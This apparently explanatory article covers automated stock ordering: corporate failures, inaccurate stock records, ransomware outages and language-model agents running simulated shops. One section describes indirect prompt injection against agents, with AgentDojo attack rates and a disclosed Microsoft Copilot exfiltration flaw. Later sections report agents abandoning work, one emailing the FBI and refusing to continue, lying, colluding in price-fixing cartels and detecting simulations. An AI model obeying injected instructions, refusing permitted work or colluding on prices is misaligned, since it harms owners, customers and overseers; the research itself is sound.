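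Many American importers and car buyers stocked up again in spring 2025, this time to get ahead of tariffs. The sales pattern is similar, since people buy earlier than they otherwise would and sales dip afterwards. Buyers can know when a tariff is due to begin, and a forecasting system could use that date if someone entered it, but the date may change. In April 2025 the US government announced steep tariffs on most of its trading partners and suspended many of the increases a week later. A company that filled its warehouse in time could therefore regret it, even if it had forecast its customers' purchases well.

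### Zillow, 2021

In 2018 Zillow started buying, renovating and reselling houses through a business called Zillow Offers, which grew quickly but ended badly. The houses were its stock, and an algorithm helped set the price it offered for each one. This differs from ordinary replenishment because every house is different and the main decision is a price. But the price also controlled how many houses Zillow bought, since more owners accept a higher offer.

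In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million and the closure of its home-flipping business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed unpredictable house prices. The business lost more than $880 million that year, according to The Real Deal (2022).

In the usual account, which Fortune describes, Zillow overpaid for houses because it trusted an algorithm that struggled with an overheated market. Investors who sued the company say Zillow overruled the algorithm. Their complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz, alleges that executives thought Zillow was losing purchases because the model priced houses too low. Court documents cited in Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* date this to June 2021,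 when Zillow missed its buying targets.

Court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) submitted to the US Supreme Court describe how Zillow allegedly responded. Under Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help Zillow catch up with its rivals, purchasing managers added "overlays" that raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also cut the work it gave renovation contractors and the rates it paid them, so many turned down jobs and unsold houses piled up.

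These are mostly allegations that no court has tested at trial. But Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed its use of manual overlays until later in November 2021, so it does not seem to dispute that they existed. The Real Deal (2021) reported that Zillow's finance chief had already told analysts that the company decided to speed up its purchases. Inman (2021) summarised a similar account from anonymous employees. One said that 74% of owners who asked for an offer were selling to Zillow, when executives had wanted 50% to 60%, and that no one slowed the buying.

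A rough calculation suggests that the overlays could have contributed substantially to the losses. Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the largest overlay, 7%, would be about $28,000 on an average house. That is almost as much as the average write-down. According to the complaint, Zillow expected to write down as much as $569 million on nearly 18,000 houses, or about $32,000 each. But the typical overlay was probably smaller than 7%, and the algorithm may well have made large errors too. Holding a house also cost $225 a day, by one employee's account, so a three-month delay in renovation added about $20,000.

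Zillow misjudged the market when selling its houses as well as when buying them. The write-down was a forecast that proved too pessimistic. Inventory losses in the last quarter of 2021 were lower than the company had expected, according to Zillow Group. Barton said in February 2022 that the houses were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected, RISMedia reported.

The lawsuit may clarify how much the overlays contributed. An appeals court ruled in September 2025 that the case could proceed as a class action, but did not decide whether the allegations were true. Zillow asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, and the trial is set for 13 September 2027, according to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026).

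None of the Zillow, Cisco and Nike cases is a clean example of software misjudging demand and sending orders that nobody could have stopped. Blaming the algorithm is convenient for a company because it makes a loss look like a technical surprise. The evidence against that explanation is strongest for Zillow and Cisco, where managers chose to buy more than caution would have suggested. Nike's software did fail, although mostly at handling orders. The three cases are therefore poor evidence of how often unreviewed ordering fails, but they do show that human involvement doesn't prevent very large mistakes.

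### Who else bears the loss

When a company orders badly, its workers often suffer too. Cisco announced about 8,500 job cuts, including 2,500 temporary and contract workers, and Zillow cut a quarter of its staff. Bad purchasing explains only part of these cuts, because Cisco's market had also slumped and Zillow was closing a whole business.

Suppliers can end up with goods the buyer no longer wants. Cisco used $329 million of its inventory reserve to settle purchase commitments, but the settlements cost $129 million less than it had set aside. Suppliers may have lost some of that difference, though they could also have sold the parts to someone else. The contract manufacturers that built electronics for companies like Cisco often had profit margins of 3% to 4%, according to strategy+business. At those margins, a manufacturer that writes off $1 million of parts needs $25 million to $33 million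 of other sales to make up for it.

Overbuying can also benefit people outside the company, as it did the homeowners who sold to Zillow at inflated prices. Zillow's contractors, however, got less work and lower pay. When Nike sent factories the wrong orders, retailers had to wait for the popular shoes, and some of their customers presumably bought another brand.

Shortages matter more when customers have no good substitute. A pharmacy that runs out of insulin, for example, can put a patient in hospital. The newsvendor formula leaves this harm out if the pharmacy counts only its own lost profit. For the earlier product that sells 20 units a day, a shortage cost of 3 gave an order-up-to level of about 151 units. If including the harm to patients raises the shortage cost to 99, the critical ratio becomes 0.99 and the level rises to about 177. The pharmacy would then have to pay to hold 26 more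 units of safety stock.

For fresh food, the missing cost may be what waste costs other people. In spring 2020, some American dairy farmers poured away milk that schools and restaurants had stopped buying. Supermarkets also throw food away when they order more than they can sell in time. If each wasted unit costs other people 2 on top of the retailer's own cost of 1, the critical ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the order-up-to level falls from 151 to 140. An ordering system that uses only the retailer's costs will keep buying the extra 11 units.

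## What happens when the system acts on false or forged data?

Ordering systems treat the stock record as correct, although it is often wrong. The product in the earlier example sells 20 units a day and has an order-up-to level of 151. Suppose its record shows 155 units but the shelf is empty, perhaps because staff booked in a delivery that went to another branch. The inventory position is above 151, so the system orders nothing. Nobody can buy the product, so the record stays at 155 and the system continues to order nothing until somebody checks the shelf.

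The 155 missing units are phantom stock, meaning units that are in the records but not on the shelf. They also distort the forecast. A run of days without sales looks like a collapse in demand, which lowers the forecast and, in turn, the order-up-to level. Corrections for censored demand don't help, because they apply only to periods when the records show that a product has run out. A report on stockouts will miss the product for the same reason.

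Phantom stock usually builds up gradually. The system only replaces units it has recorded as sold, so if a thief takes one, the shop holds one unit fewer than intended until the next count. If one unit disappears for every 100 that customers want, or 0.2 units a day, the 11 units of safety stock are gone in 55 days. From then on, the product runs out before the next delivery about half the time, rather than a quarter of the time.

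Theft is only one cause of inaccurate stock records. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, describe cashiers who save time by scanning one of two similar products twice when both cost the same. If a customer buys a strawberry yoghurt and a vanilla one, and the cashier scans the strawberry twice, the records will show one vanilla yoghurt too many and one strawberry too few. Unnoticed spoilage, short deliveries, wrong labels and customers putting items back on the wrong shelf also cause errors.

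When the record is too low, the system orders goods that the shop doesn't need. This also costs money, but the error is easier to catch, because a customer may buy an item that the records show as out of stock. Sales never reveal phantom units, which are in the records but not in the shop, because nobody can buy them.

### How often stock records are wrong

Researchers measure these errors by counting the goods in a shop and comparing the count with the records. The best-known study, *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008), examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% of the records were inaccurate. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in the errors and differences between stores for only 2.7%, so a few badly run shops cannot explain the inaccuracy.

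The 65% includes records that are wrong by a single unit, so not all of those products have a serious ordering problem. In the average store of a global retailer that Kang and Gershwin call Company A, only 51% of records matched the count exactly, but 76% were within five units of it. The remaining records, about a quarter, were off by six units or more.

In *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025) audited about 24,000 products in 11 British stores of an upmarket supermarket chain. They found that 64.7% of the records were wrong, almost the same rate as DeHoratius and Raman found. The records showed too much stock in 39.4% of cases and too little in 25.3%. Most errors were small. Where the record was too high, the median error was three units, or about a third of the stock.

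The errors were larger for products that the shop kept in greater quantities, restocked more often or had to sell within days. Fresh food therefore tends to have somewhat less accurate records, and it leaves little room for ordering mistakes because it spoils quickly. Promoted products had slightly smaller errors, perhaps because staff watch them more closely. Not every retailer has high error rates. Rekik and colleagues cite research on an American clothing retailer where about 80% of records were accurate.

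### What phantom stock costs

Kang and Gershwin simulated a product that sells about ten units a day. The supplier takes three days to deliver, and the system orders 50 units whenever the inventory position falls to 41. Nobody corrects the inventory record for a year. With no losses, the shop fails to meet 0.5% of demand. If one unit disappears for every 100 that customers want, unmet demand rises to 17%, and at 2.4 units per 100 it exceeds half.

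The losses first use up the safety stock, which is again 11 units and lasts about 110 days at the lower loss rate. The shop then starts to run out before each delivery. Later, the phantom units alone keep the inventory position above 41, so it never falls far enough to trigger an order. Kang and Gershwin call this a replenishment freeze. It is the same problem as with the 155 units in the example, but here it results from small thefts that nobody recorded.

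Fast delivery makes the problem worse in this model. At the 1% loss rate, the freeze came after an average of 349 days with two-day delivery, 225 days with one-day delivery and 95 days with instant delivery. A shop with a fast supplier can let its stock fall lower before reordering, so fewer phantom units are enough to block the order. An inflated forecast, by contrast, does more damage when delivery is slow.

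Holding more safety stock is an expensive remedy. To keep unmet demand at 0.5%, the simulated shop would have to reorder at 73 units instead of 41 if losses were 1%, and at 145 if they were 3%. Its records would still become less accurate every day. Subtracting the expected loss from the record each day worked much better. This also ended any freeze, since the record kept falling even when nothing sold. But the retailer has to know the loss rate. When the simulated shop subtracted 3% and the true loss was 1%, its average stock more than doubled.

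The 17% is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of actual losses. Somebody would probably notice if a product that normally sells ten units a day had an empty shelf for weeks. According to Rekik and colleagues, DeHoratius and Raman estimated from their own simulation that frozen products cost about 1% of sales, though they thought the true loss was higher. Some products do disappear quickly. One supermarket chain in Kang and Gershwin's paper lost batteries worth 8% of battery sales and razor blades worth 5%, although its staff may have known about some of those losses and corrected the records.

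Rekik and colleagues tried to measure the cost directly. They had all the stock in one city-centre store counted, left a similar store uncounted, and compared sales of the 5,657 products that both stores carried. They estimated that the count raised sales by about 11% over the next two months. The whole gain came from products whose records had shown more stock than the store had, as one would expect if phantom stock had been blocking orders.

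This is weak evidence for the exact figure because the comparison had only one store on each side. If a rival near the first store had closed that month, the extra customers would have looked like an effect of the count. A team also tidied the store beforehand and put misplaced goods back, which could have raised sales even if the records had stayed wrong. ECR Community's *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing*, an earlier report from an industry group, estimates the gain from correcting records at 4% to 8%. Even 4% would be a large gain for a supermarket without new customers.

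Software may find many of the errors. Cardiff University (2026) announced a machine-learning model based on 1.3 million stock checks at six grocery retailers. The university says the model correctly identifies wrong records about nine times out of ten and flags more than 80% of phantom stock before the store loses many sales. If the first figure means that nine in ten flagged records are wrong, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a clerk who picked records at random would be right about six times in ten. The second figure matters more for ordering, but it comes from a press release, not an independent trial.

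### Target Canada, 2013 to 2015

Much of Target Canada's trouble came from its product descriptions, so even a perfect stock count would not have saved it. Target, a large American discount chain, bought the leases of a failing Canadian retailer in 2011 and planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013. A year after the business collapsed, the magazine Canadian Business anonymously interviewed nearly 30 former employees about what had gone wrong.

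Target's American stores used software that the company had refined for years. To save time, the Canadian business bought a new system from SAP to hold the data on every product. That system fed two others, one that forecast demand and replenished stock and one that ran the warehouses. An error in a product's entry could therefore affect how much of the product the company ordered, whether the warehouse could process it and whether it fitted on the shelf.

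Junior staff, many of them straight out of school, had to collect details of about 75,000 products from suppliers. They entered inches where the system expected centimetres, put dimensions in the wrong order and sometimes used the wrong currency. The software did not warn them about mistakes. A team that investigated in 2012 estimated that the data was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in Target's American system.

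The replenishment software needed the exact dimensions of every product and shelf, according to Canadian Business. Suppose a shelf is 120 centimetres wide and a storage box is 12 inches wide, or about 30 centimetres. Only three boxes fit side by side. If somebody types "12" into a field meant for centimetres, the software calculates that ten will fit, and the shop may receive seven more boxes than the shelf can hold.

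Mistakes of this kind also affected cartons arriving at the warehouses. SCDigest's *Wrong Units of Measure on Cases Played Key Role in Disastrous Launch* (2014) reports that more goods were coming in than going out. A system that records a carton of 12 as one unit, for instance, will be wrong by a factor of 12 every time it uses that number.

In autumn 2012, Target paused its buyers' normal work for a "data week" so they could check their product data with suppliers. A buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 fields each, or 75,000 to 120,000 entries to verify. Staff in India then had to load the corrections into the system, and the work took two weeks instead of one. This removed the worst errors but not all of them. When the first stores opened in March 2013, customers found empty shelves while the warehouses filled up.

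Bad data was only part of the cause of Target's overstock in Canada. People made some of the worst decisions, much as they did at Nike and Cisco. The forecasting software needed years of sales history, which Target did not have in Canada, so buyers relied on very optimistic projections from the American headquarters that treated brand-new stores as if they already had loyal customers. Some senior staff warned about the supply chain a month before the opening, but the company kept to its schedule.

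Target Canada filed for creditor protection in January 2015, and about 17,600 people lost their jobs. Fortune (2015) also blames poor locations and high prices, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to bad data. Accenture, the lead consultant on the SAP project, said its work was successful and that an independent review had found no connection between Accenture and the problems. Some suppliers were left trying to recover money for goods Target had ordered in the 30 days before the filing.

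### When the data disappears

Target's replenishment software came from JDA, which later renamed itself Blue Yonder. In November 2024, criminals hit Blue Yonder with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment to unlock them. Blue Yonder's customers suddenly had to manage without software they used every day. Over the next seven months, attackers also disrupted two large British retailers, Marks and Spencer and Co-op, and United Natural Foods, an American wholesaler that is Whole Foods' main distributor.

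The table summarises what the companies said about the disruption.

| Company attacked | When it began | What happened to the flow of goods | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Yonder | 21 November 2024 | Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, lost its warehouse system for fresh food and used a backup process | Some customers recovered within days, others in December |
| Marks and Spencer | April 2025 | The company took systems offline, and food ran short in some stores | Online clothing orders resumed on 10 June, after more than six weeks, and click-and-collect in August |
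| Co-op | Late April 2025 | The company shut down parts of its computer network, and many shops had empty shelves | Systems were returning gradually by mid-May, when Co-op promised better stock |
| United Natural Foods | 5 June 2025 | The company took systems offline and could not fill many orders | Electronic ordering and invoicing were back by 26 June |

The attack on Blue Yonder did not stop stock ordering at every company that used its software. Starbucks, for example, used it to schedule staff, so café managers had to record working hours by hand. The dates for Marks and Spencer's recovery show when shoppers could buy online again, but its ordering from suppliers may have recovered earlier or later.

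Working by hand kept food moving, but Marks and Spencer told investors in May 2025 that manual processes had increased its waste and logistics costs, and that reduced availability had hurt food sales. Co-op sent extra stock to shops in remote areas, including Scottish islands, where people had few other places to buy food. This was a sensible use of human judgement, since a formula based on each shop's lost profit would not have put those customers first.

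People can't simply take over from the software, partly because shops carry so many products. The larger supermarkets that Rekik and colleagues audited carried around 15,000 each. If a manager took 20 seconds to check a shelf and choose a quantity, one round of the shop would take 83 hours. A company without its software has to simplify, for instance by sending every shop the same mix of goods. Some shops will then get too much of a product and others too little, even if the total is right.

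An attack on a supplier can also mislead a buyer's ordering system, even when the buyer's own computers work normally. If the system sends an order to a wholesaler that is offline and does not cancel it, it keeps counting the undelivered units in the inventory position. It then delays or reduces later orders, as it would after an unreported short delivery. Public accounts of the United Natural Foods attack do not show whether this happened to its customers.

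Switching the software back on does not correct the data. Staff may have moved and sold goods during the outage without updating the records, so the company needs to count its stock again. The sales history will also include weeks when shortages kept sales below demand. Unless somebody marks those weeks, the system may order too little in the same season a year later.

Marks and Spencer initially expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. Co-op later put its lost sales at £206 million, and United Natural Foods estimated its own at $350 million to $400 million. These figures cover the whole disruption, including closed websites and the cost of repairs, so they don't show how much the companies lost from the failure of automated ordering alone. The attackers did their damage by making systems unavailable and stealing data. None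 of the companies reported that the attackers had altered stock records or placed false orders.

### Deliberate deception

Someone may be able to make an ordering system buy the wrong goods without breaking into it, because the system acts on information that customers, suppliers and other outsiders help to create. Some of these outsiders may profit from a mistake. For example, a supplier might want a larger order, or a competitor might want a rival's shelves to be empty.

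Fake baskets are the most familiar example. Many online shops reserve a product for a few minutes when a customer puts it in a basket or starts to pay. Automated accounts can hold stock this way without buying it, so the product appears sold out to real customers. This happens to real shops, and OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists it as "denial of inventory" in its catalogue of automated threats.

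If the system counts reserved units as demand, fake baskets may lead it to buy more of a product that few people want. If it counts only completed sales, they may lead it to buy less of a product that real customers tried to buy and couldn't. Duplicate orders distorted Cisco's order book in a similar way. The known harm from fake baskets is that real customers lose the chance to buy. There is no well-known public case in which fake baskets caused an automated system to order the wrong amount from a supplier.

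Tampering with the forecast itself has mainly been shown in the laboratory. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020), Dang-Nhu and colleagues showed that small, carefully chosen changes to past data could greatly distort a neural network's forecast. They tested this on electricity use and share trading, not on shop orders. They also assumed that the attacker knew the model and could change its inputs, which an outsider usually can't do. Cruder tampering needs less knowledge. False sales in the history will raise a forecast, as the café's festival order did in the earlier example, but large false entries are easier to spot.

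Language-model agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, a web page or a product description, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. This can happen because the agent reads the whole message as text, and its own instructions are also text. A conventional program reads a supplier's delivery time as a number in a fixed field, so an instruction in that field is just an error.

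Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated tasks in which agents handle email, banking and travel bookings while some of the information they read contains hostile instructions. The attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to screen for attacks cut this to 8%. Models have changed a great deal since then, so these rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. But even 8% would be far too high for an agent that can spend money and reads hundreds of supplier messages, if many of those messages were hostile.

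Researchers have also found this weakness in commercial software. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have let an attacker extract a company's private data by sending a malicious email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. This case is closer to real use than a test with a simulated inbox, but it did not involve ordering stock.

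Letting a conventional formula choose the quantity gives only partial protection. If a forged message claimed a six-week delay, the formula would produce the same huge order as when the earlier agent misread six days as six weeks. This would happen even if the agent read the message correctly and ignored every hidden instruction. The agent would also need to check that the message came from the supplier and that the delay was plausible.

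There is no well-known public case of hidden instructions or forged forecasting data causing a real company's ordering system to buy the wrong stock. Staff and reporters have talked shop-running agents into bad deals, but mostly by chatting with them openly. The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because few companies let agents place orders so far and a victim would have little reason to announce the attack. The victim might not even know about it, since a forged delivery time that doubled one order would look much like a typing mistake.

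## How well do language-model agents manage stock in simulations?

Most of the evidence on how well language-model agents manage stock comes from simulated shops, where mistakes cost no real money and researchers can replay the same months repeatedly. The agent usually chooses products and prices as well as order quantities, so a good profit doesn't prove that it ordered well.

### AutoVend

AutoVend, the vending simulation described earlier, is the best of these tests for judging ordering, because it compares the agents with a conventional ordering program. Shi and colleagues built it from six months of sales records covering 99 real machines. An agent starts with 40,000 yuan and no stock. It runs 20 machines for 180 days in places such as factories, hotels and student dormitories, and can choose from 1,372 products.

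Orders go to a shared warehouse, which charges 0.03 yuan a day for each unit it holds. Customers can't buy a product until someone takes it from the warehouse to a machine, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. Products expire 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse. Demand is also censored, meaning that when a product sells out, the agent can't see how many more units customers would have bought. The final score is the agent's cash plus the purchase cost of all its unexpired stock.

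The conventional program uses the critical ratio and an order-up-to level, and estimates demand from the previous 30 days. It refills the machines once a week, favours products that have sold well, and tests which prices bring in more gross profit. It uses only information that the agents could also look up.

| System | Average final score (yuan) | Standard deviation between runs | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled |
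|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 34,000 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Conventional program | 211,000 | (one run) | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 17,000 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 27,000 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 11,000 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 42,000 | 0.60% | 42% |

Each of the five models had three runs. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs earned more than the program, and none of the other 12 runs did. Every run made a profit, so all five models could keep a simple business going.

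The agents' results also varied more than the program's. Every agent run used the same simulated world, so the differences came from the agents' choices and the random sales that followed from them. When Shi and colleagues ran the program with three different sets of random demand, its results had a standard deviation of only about 2,000 yuan.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but mainly because it put so little in the machines. On an average day, a quarter of its machines were empty, although the warehouse often held products that could have filled them. It was also one of the least profitable agents, so a company that judged the agents by waste alone would have made a poor choice. GPT-6.1 Sol kept its machines well stocked but set poor prices. Shi and colleagues estimate that better prices would have earned it about 30 yuan more per machine per day, far more than any other agent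 would have gained.

GPT-6.1 Sol was expensive compared with the other models. The published figures imply that it cost about $240 per run, while DeepSeek cost about $3. But $240 is about 1% of the extra money GPT-6.1 Sol made, so the model's price would matter little to a business of this size.

The agents did not clearly improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly from day 136 to day 165 than from day 16 to day 45. The weather and holidays also changed over those months, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

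In a test on eight weeks of real sales that the researchers had held back, the simulator predicted total sales to within 0.7%, though its error for a single machine in a single week was typically almost half of sales. The researchers chose the profit margins, shelf lives and customers' sensitivity to price themselves. They also wrote both the simulator and the conventional program, so the program may work better in the simulation than it would in reality. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead is probably too large to be luck, but nobody knows whether it would hold with other products or costs.

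### Mistakes in the AutoVend logs

The agents made some mistakes that a conventional program would be unlikely to make. Between days 136 and 169 of one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times. Some of the products needed restocking, but others had not sold during that period. The agent bought 80 more units of one of the unsold products when the warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units of it.

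An order-up-to rule would have bought none. Storing that one product cost about 65 yuan a day, compared with the 80 yuan a day the agent paid in fixed fees for all 20 machines.

In another run, Kimi K3 planned deliveries to seven sites without checking whether the warehouse had enough of each product. It had seen only the total stock of 4,701 units. The simulator rejected all 49 transfers, and the agent ended the day and waited for its next order to arrive.

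GLM-5.3-Flash corrected a mistake and then repeated it. On day 163 it made four requests for four units each of the same product, but the warehouse had only three units left. After the simulator rejected the requests, the agent sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them in the same way. A programmer's correction to a conventional system normally lasts, but an agent has to remember a correction, or write it down and reread it at the right time.

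DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent staff to restock machines too often. It sent them to one campus machine on consecutive days, although the machine had earned only 5.14 yuan in gross profit between the visits. The second visit cost 35 yuan and added four units.

Wasteful orders are harder to catch than invalid ones. The simulator could block the impossible transfers automatically, but it accepted the 80 surplus units because the agent was allowed to buy them. Shi and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur.

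### Other simulated shops

Three other simulations from 2026 cover different kinds of business. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts each agent in charge of a supermarket. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop that buys each item only after a customer has ordered it. Qiming Shi led both MerchantBench and AutoVend. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent run up to four online shops and bargain with suppliers, some of whom cheat.

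| Simulation | Business | Results reported | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVend | 20 vending machines, 180 days | Average of three runs, five models | A conventional ordering program | One model beat the program |
| RetailBench | Supermarket with 96 products, 180 days | Best run of each of seven models | A program that sees hidden data | Two models lasted 180 days, and both lost money |
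| MerchantBench | Online shop that holds no stock, 365 days | Average of three runs, eight models with two sets of supporting software | Three people new to online selling | The best combination ended with 27% of the people's average |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops, 365 days | Average of five runs, 18 models | The 100,000 yuan each agent started with | The best model averaged 1.43 million yuan, and 10 of 90 runs went bankrupt |

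The supermarket results look the worst, even though Zhang and colleagues reported only each model's best run. The agent starts with 30,000 and pays 600 a day in rent, or 108,000 over the full period. Five of the seven models failed to last that long. GPT-5.5 did best, ending with 24,351, so it earned almost enough to cover the rent. The comparison program ended with 131,510, but it could see information that no shopkeeper has, so its score is a better estimate of what an ideal manager could have made than of what a realistic ordering system would have made.

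The agents probably did poorly in part because they monitored too few products. The better shops sold more than 30 different products a day, but the agents typically checked or changed between one and eight. A conventional program recalculates every product each time it runs. The agents also bought from the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and from the best-quality one only 22% of the time, although poor quality led to returns and bad reviews.

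MerchantBench provides little evidence about order quantities because its shop never holds stock. It is more useful as a test of whether an agent keeps working for a year. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. In another, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly concluded on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285, and stopped adding products with 83 days left. In a shop that holds stock, similar inactivity would let the stock run out.

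Shi and colleagues also tested a simple program that replaced unavailable products with items from a daily market report. Ten of the 16 combinations of model and software beat it. Agents did better against this program than against the one in AutoVend, but this one was much cruder, and whether agents beat a rule depends a great deal on how good the rule is.

E-Commerce Bench gives the clearest evidence that overstock can ruin an agent's business. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four shops with goods in January, could not sell enough of them, and went bankrupt in May. Money from sales took at least nine days to arrive, and a shop closed if its bank account stayed overdrawn for ten mornings in a row. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17, before receiving any sales revenue.

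Across all the runs, the shops' bank accounts were overdrawn on a total of 177 days. On 66 of those days, the agent had enough money in its account on the sales platform to cover the shortfall but had not withdrawn it.

Agents in this simulation also repeated costly mistakes. Of 1,141 deals with dishonest suppliers, 943 involved a product that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. Agents received no message identifying the supplier of a bad batch, but they had a tool for tracing returns to the supplier. Fan and colleagues have a conflict of interest because they work for or with Alibaba and rank its Qwen3.8-Max-Preview first among models that anyone can download, though they place four competitors' models above it overall.

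### Human-like ordering biases

When an agent runs a whole simulated shop, it is hard to separate the effects of bad orders from those of bad prices. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested ordering more directly in *AIM-Bench*. Among other tasks, they gave five models 20 rounds of the newsvendor problem, in which the best order quantity is known. They looked for two biases that people often show.

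One is ordering too close to average demand. Zhao and colleagues describe it with a formula:

order = average demand + a × (best order − average demand)

A buyer orders the best quantity when a is 1 and average demand when a is 0. Suppose average demand is 140 units and the best order is 166 because running out costs more than overstocking. A buyer with an a of 0.5 orders 153 and runs out too often. If overstocking costs more and the best order is 120, the same buyer orders 130 and has too much left over. The bias can cause shortages or waste, depending on the product.

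The other bias is demand chasing, which means ordering more after a busy day and less after a quiet one, even when one day's demand doesn't help predict the next. It was measured as the correlation between each order and the previous round's demand, which should be zero if the buyer isn't chasing demand.

Most of the models showed biases like these. GPT-4.1 and one of Google's Gemini 2.5 models largely avoided them in the newsvendor problem, but did poorly when several simulated firms ordered from one another. These models date from 2025, so the results are a weak guide to how strongly current ones are biased. The test is still worth repeating, because a company could easily miss an agent that always leans towards the average if each order looks reasonable by itself.

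### From Vending-Bench to Vending-Bench 2

Most of these shop simulations follow the example of *Vending-Bench*, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025. They founded Andon Labs, a company that also lets agents run real shops. In the simulation, an agent started with $500 and one vending machine, and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered goods by email, and another language model wrote the suppliers' replies.

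Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476, because it misread a delivery date. A supplier's email gave the day the goods should arrive, and the agent tried to stock the machine before they came. When this didn't work, the agent concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed, though it could have waited or checked again later.

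The simulation had no way to close the business, so the $2 fee continued. The agent treated the charge as theft and wrote an email reporting it to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to continue, although it still had almost all of its money. Other models failed after similar misreadings. In one run, o3-mini started writing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

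The timing of the failures did not fit Backlund and Petersson's suspicion that the agents might fail because their memory had filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling, on average, 51 days after its memory was full, and two other models stopped before theirs was. These models are now obsolete, and reports of such dramatic collapses are less common in the newer simulations. But more than a year later, Kimi K2.6 stopped running a shop in MerchantBench in much the same way.

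Andon Labs has since made the task harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version covers a full year, adds hostile suppliers and delivery problems, and averages each model's score over five runs. In another version, called the Arena, several agents compete, each running one machine.

The latest reported Vending-Bench results are mixed. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary of Andon Labs' work, ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first. It also mentions lying and collusion among the agents, but it covers both real and simulated businesses. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that tracks news about the company, reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 did worse than expected and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs.

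Both accounts are secondhand, so they are weak evidence of how common or serious the behaviour was. Claude Fable 5 came second of 18 in E-Commerce Bench, where it had no competing agents to make agreements with, so its result in one simulated market was a poor guide to its result in the other.

### What a profit score hides

An agent can have a high average result even if some of its runs go bankrupt. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5 finished third with an average of 702,000 yuan, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 498,000. But two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt, and none of Claude Opus 4.8's did. If the bankrupt runs ended with about nothing, GPT-5.5's other three averaged about 1.17 million yuan. An investor with money in many such shops might prefer GPT-5.5, but the owner of a single shop probably would not.

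Three or five runs are also too few to find rare failures. If an agent ruins the business in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing no such failure is 73% in three runs and 59% in five. A retailer that wants to put an agent in 100 shops can therefore take little reassurance from these simulations, even if none of the runs failed.

An overstocked business could score well in one simulation and poorly in another, depending on whether unsold goods count. AutoVend counts unexpired goods at the price the agent paid, so the 80 surplus units that Kimi K3 bought near the end did not lower its score when it bought them. In its highest-scoring run on the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying products instead of using those in storage, and it finished with less cash than it started with. E-Commerce Bench counts only money, so unsold goods add nothing to the final score.

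The score also doesn't show how the agent made its money. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in E-Commerce Bench, but 18% of its spending on orders went to dishonest suppliers, compared with 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. It could still make a profit because those suppliers usually delivered most of the goods and charged prices within the normal range. Defective batches accounted for more than half of the money that all the models lost to such suppliers, so some customers may well have been unhappy. A real company might also face safety complaints, which the simulation leaves out.

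Price-fixing is harder to notice because it raises the score. Suppose two agents each buy drinks for 1, sell them for 2, and sell 100 a day, for a daily profit of 100. If they agree to charge 3 and each agent's sales fall to 80, each makes 160. A researcher who looked only at profit would record a 60% improvement, even though neither agent has become better at managing stock and customers pay more for fewer drinks.

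Someone reading the agents' messages could find an agreement like this if the agents made it in writing. But the same agents might behave differently in a real shop, because models sometimes detect that they are in a simulation. ZenML reports that this is one reason Andon Labs now copies its real businesses into simulations, so that it can test agents repeatedly in a more believable setting.

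## What happened when agents ran real shops?

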